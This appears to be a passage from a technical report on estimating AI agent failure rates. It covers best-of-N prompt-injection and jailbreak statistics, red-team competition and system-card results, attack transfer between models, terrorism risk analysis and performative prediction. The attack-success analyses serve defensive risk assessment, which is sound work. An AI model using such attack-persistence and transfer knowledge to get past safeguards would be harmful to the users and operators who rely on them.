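### When attackers try again

If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in N = 100 attempts is 63%. But a 1% success rate could also mean that one target in 100 is always vulnerable and the other 99 never are. In that case, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen target have only a 1% chance of any success. A tester who knows only the average success rate per attempt can't distinguish the two cases, because it is 1% in both.

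Most real cases lie between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each target its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of targets that remain unbroken then falls as a power of the number of attempts:

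share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α is small when many targets are almost invulnerable. Suppose attackers have broken 60% of targets after 100 attempts each. If α is 0.3, they will have broken about 80% after 1,000 attempts. If α is 1, they will have broken 96%. (The paper's text describes a small α as meaning fast growth, but its formula gives the opposite.)

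A simpler method calculates each target's attack success rate from the test and puts it into the formula for independent attempts. This underestimates the risk from targets that haven't failed yet. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of breaking a target, the target has a 61% chance of surviving 100 test attempts. The simple method would then predict that it never fails, although 1,000 attempts would break it 99% of the time.

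Feng, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attack methods, two chatbots and two judging procedures. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The simple method was off by 12.0 percentage points on average and theirs by 1.7. Their largest error was about six points, a prediction of 82.5% against an actual 88.6%. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. A test with one attempt per request would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for a persistent attacker.

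These were requests to chatbots rather than agent tasks, and Feng, Liu and colleagues warn that the fitted values may change with a different set of requests. The beta distribution also gives every target some chance of failing, so the predicted attack success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. This prediction is too pessimistic for an agent that has no permission to delete files, since no number of attempts could make it delete one.

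### Data that separate the two cases

A tester needs results for each target to find out whether a few targets account for most of the successes. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table adds the number of scenarios that attackers would be expected to break if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. All of these tests ran with the models' extended reasoning on and without additional safeguards.

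| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, browser | 10 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 12 |

The computer-use result is close to the extreme case in which a few targets are vulnerable and the rest are safe. All 15 successes came from one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13 scenarios. In the browser test, four times as many attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but attackers broke almost the same number of scenarios for both models. Most of the difference came from how easily attackers could repeat a success in a scenario they had already broken.

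A safeguard can also move the two measures in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a detector for planted instructions to the coding test, the share of successful attempts against another model, Claude Mythos 5, fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The detector probably didn't make any scenario more vulnerable, and the rise may be due to chance, but readers would judge the safeguard differently depending on which measure they saw.

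With its strongest browser safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood all 1,290 attack attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt would be about 0.23%. But results cluster by scenario, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios instead of the attempts. The 95% upper bound is then about 2.3% for the share of similar scenarios that attackers of this kind could break within ten attempts.

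Success rates at several attempt budgets also help to distinguish the cases. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The rates at one and ten attempts are compatible with targets that are nearly equally vulnerable, and the gap from independence becomes obvious only at 100. Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reported from its February 2026 system card that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, whereas independent attempts would have passed 99% by the 24th.

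### Results from competitions and system cards

Two public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan provide the largest sets of attacks on agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
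| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The models, scenarios and definitions of success all changed, so the similar success rates don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. In 2026, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The 2025 results also include an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently calculated per session, and a session can contain several attempts.

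Participants in a 2025 competition broke every model in every scenario. The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. Because these attacks had already worked, an attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts.

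The 2026 success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. The gap was much smaller when counted by scenario. Participants broke all 37 scenarios in the main results for Gemini and 13 for Opus. An organization would care more about the per-attempt rate if it faced a few casual attackers, and more about the number of scenarios broken if it faced a determined group.

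Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as real-world attack frequencies. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers seldom have. A more skilled attacker with the same information could still exceed these rates, because they average over beginners and experts, and a small number of participants contributed a disproportionate share of the results.

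System cards now use a benchmark built on this work. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from 28 newer scenarios, chosen because they worked on several models. It reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
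| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Opus 5 had the lowest rate in that comparison, but Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the same benchmark. The comparison between companies is also imperfect because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some.

A different set of attacks can reverse a ranking. In Anthropic's test, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at rates of 20.0% against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI tested the same models with an automated attacker it had trained. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the average success rates for instructions hidden in content as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94%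 for Luna, which puts Sol last. The tests also measured success differently, so both rankings could be correct. A customer choosing between the three models would still need to know which test's attacks are more like the ones it expects.

Fixed collections of attacks also become outdated. Anthropic has stopped reporting the 2025 benchmark because its recent models resist almost all of those attacks. Resisting them is little evidence that a model can resist attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adjusted their methods to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

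Failed attacks are hard to interpret for the same reason. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If future attacks were random draws from the same population, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt would be 0.05%. But Willison argued that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

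### The dispute over terrorism risk

Security analysts had already argued about whether an attacker's choices can be assigned probabilities. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree, which breaks an attack into successive steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. The steps included starting an attack, choosing a biological agent and selecting a target. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee concluded that event trees alone cannot model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions to achieve their aims.

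Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in 2010. They calculated risk as

risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

They argued that each probability expresses the analyst's current knowledge, as it would for an earthquake or an engineering failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker acts on the attacker's own knowledge, which may differ from the analyst's. An attacker may even use the defender's estimates. Publishing a ranking of the most likely attacks makes the ranking wrong if terrorists then avoid the attacks at the top of it.

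Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect only against B, which reduces the deaths from B to 100,000, or divide the defences, which reduces the deaths from either attack to 200,000. If the attacker always chooses B, protecting against B saves 540,000 lives on average and dividing the defences saves 480,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Protecting against B still saves 540,000 lives, but dividing the defences now saves 576,000, so it becomes the better choice even though the defender's estimates of success haven't changed.

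Attackers can often research an AI agent's weaknesses by trying attacks on it. A failed attempt may cost a few cents and show the attacker which routes to abandon, so assuming that attackers will learn before committing themselves seems even more reasonable here than for bioterrorism.

Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox give this invented example:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
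|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier for both groups, and A looks easier in the totals only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the totals would protect against A. If that protection drives everyone to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Competition data can mislead in the same way, because participants choose their own targets. A scenario that attracts the best participants can look weaker than one that only beginners tried. Results broken down by participant would help detect this.

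One response is to ask intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know. In a rejoinder, Brown and Cox argue that this may be worse than useless when attackers know things the analysts don't. They prefer robust analysis, in which the defender considers every attack probability consistent with what the defender knows and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

Others proposed modelling the attacker's decisions directly. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists John Hall's *The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory* and an "intelligent adversary" model of bioterrorism by Parnell, Smith and Moxley. In the standard game-theory approach, each side knows the other's options and goals and chooses its best response. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender still models the attacker as pursuing a goal, but treats the attacker's goals, beliefs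 and resources as uncertain. The defender then calculates the attacker's best choice for many plausible combinations of these, which gives a probability for each attack.

Suppose an attacker can reach an agent through web pages, where 3% of attempts succeed, or through email, where 1% succeed. Experts expect 70% of attacks to use web pages, so the average success rate is 2.4%. The developer then adds a filter that lowers the rate for web pages to 0.5%. Different methods predict different overall success rates after this change because they assume different attackers.

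| Method | Attacker's knowledge | Attacker's goals | Success rate after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited attack probabilities | Not modelled; attackers keep using the same mix | Included only in the experts' judgement | 0.65% |
| Game theory | Knows about the filter | Known to the defender; here, any success is equally good | 1% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Uncertain; here, a 60% chance of learning about the filter and switching to email | Uncertain in general; here, the same as above | 0.86% |
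| Robust analysis | Could be anything in a stated set | Could vary within the set | Up to 1% |

The first row shows the mistake Brown and Cox warn about, since it assumes attackers will keep using web pages after the filter makes email the better choice. Game theory avoids this mistake but depends on knowing the attacker's goals. An attacker who wants something available only through email would have used email from the start, so the filter would have no effect on them. Adversarial risk analysis can include both kinds of attacker, but someone still has to supply the 60%. The method replaces a guess about what attackers will do with guesses about what they know and want, which are easier to examine but not necessarily more accurate.

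Assuming the strongest possible attacker can also distort decisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized such assessments for historically concentrating on unlikely worst cases and giving little thought to what adversaries could actually do. For AI agents, this is a reason to state the attacker's skill and budget, since assuming an attacker with no limits would rule out almost any agent that reads outside content.

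### Three ways to report the result

Opus 5's computer-use test illustrates the main ways to report an attack rate. Attackers succeeded on 7.5% of attempts in the weakest scenario and never in the other 13. The figures below assume that these rates hold in real use and that attempts within the weakest scenario are independent. The first row also assumes that 0.01% of demands are hostile.

| Report | Result | Decision it serves |
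|---|---|---|
| Rate under a stated attacker mix | 0.54 successes per million demands if attackers spread their attempts evenly; 7.5 if they all use the weakest scenario | How much to spend on attacks compared with other failures |
| Worst case within an attempt budget | 54% after ten attempts; almost certain after 200 | Whether to allow an action that could cause irreversible harm |
| Cost of a successful attack | 13 attempts on average; 39 for a 95% chance | Which defences would make an attack unprofitable |

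A failure rate calculated for a stated mix of hostile and ordinary inputs can go directly into the failure-rate formula. An operator can then compare attacks with ordinary mistakes and plan for expected losses. Because the hostile share is so uncertain, the operator should calculate the rate for several shares and for attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

Testers can measure the worst case within an attempt budget without estimating what share of inputs is hostile. This measure suits decisions about whether an agent may transfer money or delete a database, where one successful attack could be unacceptable even if attacks are rare. Testers have to state the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the scenarios covered, because the measured worst case includes only the attacks somebody tried.

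The cost of an attack is useful for comparing defences because an assessor can weigh it against what the attacker would gain. Feng, Liu and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by estimating how many attempts per request it takes to break 95% of their harmful requests. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted about 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the real numbers were 484, 320 and 223. To convert attempts into money, an assessor also needs the price of each attempt, including the attacker's time and the risk of detection. The 2026 competition paid out less than $5 in prizes per successful attack, but that isn't a market price, since participants may also have competed for experience or reputation. A high cost deters only attackers who want a profit, since someone who wants to damage a particular company may pay far more than the attack earns.

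An attacker can also develop an attack on one model before using it on another. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. One group of almost identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The first success may take hundreds of attempts, while later attackers need only a copy, so an assessor should report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it.

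## Experiments that change only the assumed distribution

One way to measure how much the input distribution matters is to keep the system the same, change the assumed mix of demands and recalculate the failure rate. Software engineers who tried something close to this reached conflicting conclusions.

### A disagreement among software engineers

The early studies tested reliability-growth models. Developers test a program, fix each fault they find and record the times between failures. They then fit a curve to those times and extend it to predict how often the program will fail in use. In *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, Musa (1994) studied how errors in the assumed input distribution affect field failure intensity, the number of failures per unit of time in use. Two other teams studied how the assumed distribution affects the models' predictions.

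In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates*, Chen, Mathur and Rego represented programs as randomly generated flow graphs. They introduced errors into the operational profile and estimated reliability with four models, two of which also accounted for test coverage. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile.

In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) studied a software system whose faults they already knew, so they could compare the models' predictions with measured reliability under several operational profiles. Errors in the profile did not heavily affect the predictions, though the size of the effect depended on how accurately the system had been tested.

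The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because an error can grow nonlinearly and still be small. The amount of testing could also explain part of the difference. In a growth study, the profile determines which faults the developers find, so a wrong profile leaves different faults in the program. Suppose a fault causes one failure per 1,000 customer uses, but testers use the faulty feature half as often as customers do. The fault then causes one failure per 2,000 tests, so it is more likely to remain after testing. The table shows the expected failures from this fault per million uses.

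| Tests | Correct profile | Feature tested half as often | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 607 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 82 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 0.000002 | 0.05 | 22,000 |

The ratio grows exponentially with testing, but after 20,000 tests both failure rates are tiny. The program would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the profile if we measured relative error, but insensitive if we measured absolute error. Neither team tested this explanation.

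Bishop's reactor-shutdown program, described earlier, shows how much the test inputs matter when the faults stay the same. The predicted factors of 1.21 after evenly spread tests and 346 after mid-range tests cover only the three input distributions that Bishop tried. For any possible distribution, the limits on these factors were 6.6 and 1,059. Shifting the tests slightly towards extreme inputs lowered the limit to 5.0, probably because much of the program's logic checks for values near the edge of the range. A wrong input distribution can also make an estimate too pessimistic. The calculated failure rate fell when Bishop switched from evenly spread inputs to mid-range ones.

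A change of profile can have a large relative effect on the parts of a program that users seldom reach. *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile* (Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova, 2003) models use as a series of moves between components, each with its own probability. It calculates an upper limit on how much a change in those probabilities could alter each component's share of use. For an antenna-design program, the limit is 29% for the most-used component and 81% for the least-used one. These are worst cases. In the paper's example, the change of profile lowers the least-used component's share by only 8%, and that of a more heavily used component by 19%.

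### Layers of shares and sets of priors

Reweighting an AI model's test results doesn't change the model, so the effect of the task mix is easier to isolate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* proposes a reweighting method called HIP-LLM. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into subdomains. The assessor supplies each domain's share of all tasks and each subdomain's share of its domain. HIP-LLM multiplies the success probabilities by these shares and adds the results, first within each domain and then across domains.

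The success probabilities come from Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (what the assessor believed before testing) and updates it with the test results. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so good results on one coding test raise the estimate for a second, especially if the second has few results. HIP-LLM treats different domains as independent.

Because the choice of prior is partly a guess, HIP-LLM uses a set of priors and reports an envelope, the range of answers they give. In a simplified example with one class of task, an agent fails three of ten tests. A prior works like imaginary earlier results, so imagining two failures and two successes gives an estimated failure probability of 5/14, or 36%. If each imagined count can be anything from one to three, the estimate ranges from 29% to 43%. With 300 failures in 1,000 tests, the same priors give a range of only 30.0%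 to 30.2%.

More tests shrink the part of the envelope that comes from the priors, even if the tests have the wrong mix, so a narrow envelope is no evidence that the shares are right. HIP-LLM lets the assessor treat the shares as uncertain too, but its main experiments use fixed ones. In *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo use a two-stage Bayesian calculation to include uncertainty about the profile, and demonstrate it on real web services. They designed it for cases where the profile in use differs from the tested one or keeps changing.

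HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. That suits benchmark questions, but it rules out agents that carry memory between tasks.

### Reweighting benchmark questions

Reweighting a benchmark changes only the share of each kind of task, whereas the WildChat replays described earlier changed the source of the conversations, which altered many things at once. HIP-LLM ran four models on two coding tests and two reading tests. The reading tests were BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions and 55.2% of the RACE-H questions.

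The team then assumed that RACE-H questions made up 10%, 51.7% or 90% of reading tasks. The middle figure reflects the sizes of the two datasets and the others are illustrative, so none is based on real use. The failure rates below are calculated from the accuracy scores without a prior.

| Model | BoolQ only | 10% RACE-H | 51.7% RACE-H | 90% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 12.7% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
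| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 13.1% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 11.7% | 11.9% | 12.9% | 13.9% |

GPT-4o is the best of the four on BoolQ alone. It loses its lead once RACE-H makes up about 3% of the mix, and it is last by the time that share reaches 8%. The exact crossing points are uncertain because the BoolQ scores are close together. Haiku goes from last to first as the RACE-H share rises, overtaking Sonnet at about 47%.

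The effect is larger for a run of tasks. If tasks are independent, GPT-4o has a 26% chance of completing ten in a row when 10% are RACE-H questions, but a 0.5% chance when 90% are. Sonnet's chance falls from 33% to 19%.

The paper's description of Sonnet as comparatively robust applies only to the mix of reading questions. With shares based on dataset size, Sonnet fails about 52% of coding tasks and 13% of reading tasks. Increasing coding's share from 14.9% to 50% would raise Sonnet's overall failure rate from 19% to 32%.

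The paper's results for GPT-4o on RACE-H are inconsistent. The accuracy table and the reweighting experiment both use a score of about 55%, but the description of another figure ranks GPT-4o second only to Sonnet on that test. The overall results also give all four models a success probability of at least 0.80, while the accuracy table implies about 0.68 for GPT-4o. The low score is surprising because the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82.0%. If 55.2% is a mistake, GPT-4o is much less sensitive to the mix than the table suggests.

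In a separate simulation, the team knew the true success probability, 58.6%, and the true shares. The team compared estimates based on the true shares, on shares with errors of up to 20%, and on shares taken from the dataset sizes. The table shows the errors of the simplest method, which treats each class separately and uses a neutral prior.

| Shares used | Error with 1,900 tests | Error with 19,000 tests |
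|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0.78 points | 0.68 points |
| True shares with errors of up to 20% | 1.20 points | 0.27 points |
| Dataset sizes | 1.27 points | 0.47 points |

With the larger sample, the true shares gave the worst result. This is probably chance, since the 90% interval for that estimate extends about 0.9 points either way. The wrong shares moved the estimate by less than half a point, which can happen when the errors in the shares largely cancel out. HIP-LLM's own results for the larger sample are harder to use because two of its three estimates fall outside their 90% intervals.

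### Different wordings of the same task

Reweighting whole tests assumes that each test has a single failure probability, but the earlier results for LLaMA-2-13B and Phi-4 showed that this probability can depend heavily on wording. Suppose one user in 1,000 chose the rewording that gave Phi-4 a 19% chance of responding harmfully, and everyone else used the original wording, which gave it a chance of about one in a million. The average failure probability would be about 190 in a million, and almost all failures would come from the rare wording. A test that used only the original wording would underestimate the rate by a factor of about 190.

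Wording could also change which model looks best. GPT-4o's lead over Sonnet on BoolQ is only 0.9 points, so a prompt format that slightly favoured Sonnet would reverse it. Newer models may be less sensitive to format than LLaMA-2-13B, but an assessor comparing two models this close should still test several wordings of each question and check whether the same model scores higher each time.

### Letting a share vary within a range

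An assessor who estimates shares from a log can carry the uncertainty into the failure rate. The range that Tunctürk and colleagues calculate for each class's expected share, mentioned earlier, comes from the imprecise Dirichlet model:

lowest share = m ÷ (M + s)

highest share = (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

Here M is the number of records in the log, m is the number that belong to the class, and s is the weight given to the prior. With s = 2 and a log of 1,000 records, the expected share is between 19.96% and 20.16% for a class with 200 records, and between 0% and 0.2% for a class with none. The two ranges are equally wide, so the width matters much more for the rare class.

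This range reflects only the choice of prior, not sampling error. With 200 of 1,000 records in the common class, sampling error alone means its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17.5% to 22.5%, so an assessor who used only the formula would greatly overstate how precisely the log measures that share.

Tunctürk and colleagues had no log for their chemical-hazard system, so instead of using the formula, they assumed that 20% of substances would have one hazard statement and 80% would have several. Three models read the same page about each substance, and the system kept each hazard code that a majority reported. With the 20% fixed, the envelope for the system's failure probability ran from 3.6% to 6.2%. When they let that share range from 5% to 35%, the envelope widened to between 2.9% and 6.7%.

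They concluded that, for this range of shares, the evidence about the agents limited the estimate more than the evidence about usage did. The same calculation gives a different answer for one of the three models on its own.

| System | Envelope, share fixed at 20% | Envelope, share from 5% to 35% | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of all three | 3.6–6.2% | 2.9–6.7% | 0.026 to 0.038 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05–3.6% | 0.03–4.4% | 0.036 to 0.043 |
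| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2–12.6% | 6.7–12.8% | 0.044 to 0.061 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9–37.7% | 27.6–42.2% | 0.038 to 0.146 |

Qwen failed 30 of 70 runs on substances with several hazard statements and none of 20 on substances with one. These failure rates are so far apart that the uncertain share accounts for most of the width of its envelope.

The experiment used only nine substances, two of them with a single statement, and the researchers did not choose them at random. When they counted each substance once instead of each run, the envelope for the vote was 4.8% to 40.7%, far wider than any effect of the shares. The range of 5% to 35% was illustrative too. With s = 2, the formula would give a range that wide only for a log of about five records.

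*Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram, 2004) derives a formula that splits the variance of a reliability estimate into a part from usage and a part from component failures. A similar split is possible for customer A from the earlier example, whose failure rate is 0.31%. With 3,000 tests allocated in proportion to use, the test results contribute a standard error of 0.100 percentage points, and estimating the usage shares from 10,000 log records contributes 0.008 points. But switching to customer B's mix would raise the failure rate by 0.35 points, about 40 times the standard error from estimating the shares.

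### Checking a published rate

A reader can make a rough check of any published failure rate without knowing the full input distribution. Call the published rate r, and choose a kind of demand that might be more common in use than in the test, with failure probability f. If these demands replace a share x of the tested mix, the new rate is r + x × (f − r). The share needed to reach a limit L is

x = (L − r) ÷ (f − r)

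In OpenAI's figures for harassment by GPT-5.5, given earlier, the estimated rate in ordinary traffic was 0.056% of turns, and the failure rate on the challenge set was about 17.8%. The rate in ordinary traffic would double if x were 0.056 ÷ (17.8 − 0.056), or about 0.3%, which means replacing about three turns in every 1,000 with prompts as hard as those in the challenge set. That might well happen on an online forum with heated arguments, but it is unlikely at a company that uses the model to sort invoices. The result is approximate because the two figures may not define or detect harassment in the same way.

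If f is unknown, setting it to 100% gives the smallest share that could cause the change. For GPT-5.5, that share is 0.056%, or about six turns in 10,000.

Readers can check a ranking with a similar calculation. If one model leads by d points on the tested mix but trails by t points on another kind of demand, the ranking reverses when that other kind makes up more than d ÷ (d + t) of use. GPT-4o leads Sonnet by 0.9 points on BoolQ and trails by 28.8 points on RACE-H, which gives the 3% crossing point above. If t is unknown, readers can try a few plausible values. A one-point lead would hold at a 5% share of other demands only if the model trailed by less than 19 points on them.

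## How users and attackers change the distribution after release

The mix of inputs keeps changing after release, so an estimated failure rate can become wrong even if the agent stays the same. Some of this change would happen with any agent. Students bring less coursework during the holidays, a news event prompts many similar questions, and a new tool introduces unfamiliar file types. The rest is strategic response, in which users or attackers change what they do because of how the agent behaves. Users give bigger jobs to an agent as they come to trust it, and attackers reuse tricks that worked.

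Old logs can help an assessor forecast seasonal changes because they cover earlier holidays. They help much less in forecasting how users and attackers will respond strategically to the new agent, because nobody has used it yet.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Economists encountered this problem long before AI developers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described. In the best-known version, the Lucas critique of 1976, Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one government policy may fail under another, because people adjust their plans to the new policy. Similarly, a log from an old agent records what people asked of that agent, and they may ask for something else once the agent changes.

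"Strategic Classification," a 2016 machine-learning paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models people who want a particular decision. An organization commits to a decision rule, and people then change whatever the rule measures if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. A customer-service agent that gives refunds for damaged goods but not for unwanted ones would soon receive more damage claims.

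In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended the idea to any change that a deployed model causes in its own data. Their distribution map pairs each possible model with the distribution that deploying it would produce. An agent's failure rate in use is therefore its failure rate on the distribution that its own deployment produces. Deployment can change both the inputs and the outcomes for a given input (*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, 2026). For an agent, both the share of hard tasks and the probability of failure on those tasks can change.

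### A better agent with a higher failure rate

In a hypothetical example, an agent fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. Hard tasks make up 10% of its work, so it fails on 1.9% of all tasks. The developer then releases a new agent that halves both failure rates. With the old mix of tasks, the new agent would fail on 0.95%. But users trust it with more hard tasks, which grow to 40% of its work, so it fails on 2.3% of all tasks.

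| | 10% hard tasks | 40% hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| New agent | 0.95% | 2.3% |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's error after deployment in the same way, into its error on the old distribution (here 0.95%) and the change caused by the new distribution (here 1.35 points). Replaying old conversations estimates only the first part. The overall rate no longer shows the improvement once hard tasks exceed about 31% of the mix.

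Users may still be better off. A team that gave the old agent 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones each month had 19 failures. If it gives the new agent the same easy tasks and 600 hard ones, it has about 35 failures, but the agent completes 570 hard tasks instead of 90. Whether the team is better off depends on how much harm the failures do and how it would otherwise have done the extra 500 hard tasks.

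The failure rate can also fall without any improvement in the agent. Suppose users of the old agent learn which tasks it gets wrong and do most of those themselves. If hard tasks fall from 10% to 2% of the mix, the failure rate falls from 1.9% to about 1.2%. A developer who saw only the lower failure rate might credit a recent update.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 38% of developers said they worked without a coding agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task, and 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task. The stronger of two models may therefore receive harder work on the same day in the same product, and its failure rate in use could make it look worse than the weaker one.

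Selection of this kind can also affect experiments. METR, a research organization that studies AI's effect on software developers, reported that selection problems affected its productivity study, including which tasks were in it (METR, 2026). METR expects that participants would follow the design more closely in shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

### Stable points

A developer who publishes a forecast could try to account for how users will react to it. Suppose users give the new agent fewer hard tasks when the published failure rate is higher, so that 50% of their tasks are hard after a forecast of 1%, 40% after a forecast of 2%, and so on. A forecast of 0.95% then leads to a real rate of about 2.8%. If the developer publishes 2.8% instead, users assign fewer hard tasks and the real rate is about 1.9%. Publishing 1.9% leads to 2.3%, and repeating the process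 brings the forecast and the real rate together at about 2.2%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, with proving in 1954 that a forecast matching the outcome exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

In this example, each error is 45% as large as the one before. If users reacted three times as strongly, each error would be 135% as large as the one before, and the forecasts would move away from the answer.

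Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for retraining. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data from its own deployment would give the same model again. Repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the distribution moves when the model's parameters change, β measures how much the training signal changes when the data changes, and γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from their best values. If the left-hand side is 0.45, each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most 45% of its previous value.

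The proof requires the error to curve upwards in every direction around a single best model. The training of large neural networks doesn't meet this condition, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that convergence isn't guaranteed if any condition fails. The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, but users may need weeks to learn what an agent can do. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) offers methods that don't require the distribution to change smoothly and that need exponentially fewer deployments. Needing fewer deployments would matter for agents because each one involves a release and a wait for users to adjust.

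A stable model can still be a bad one. If an agent is so bad at hard tasks that nobody brings it any, its logs contain only easy tasks, and retraining on those logs gives the developer no reason to improve it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Aiming for the lowest failure rate can also be a mistake, because a developer can lower it by "steering", which means pushing use towards easier inputs. Discouraging all hard tasks would cut the new agent's failure rate to 0.5%, but the team in the example would lose its 570 completed hard tasks.

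### Delegation to coding agents

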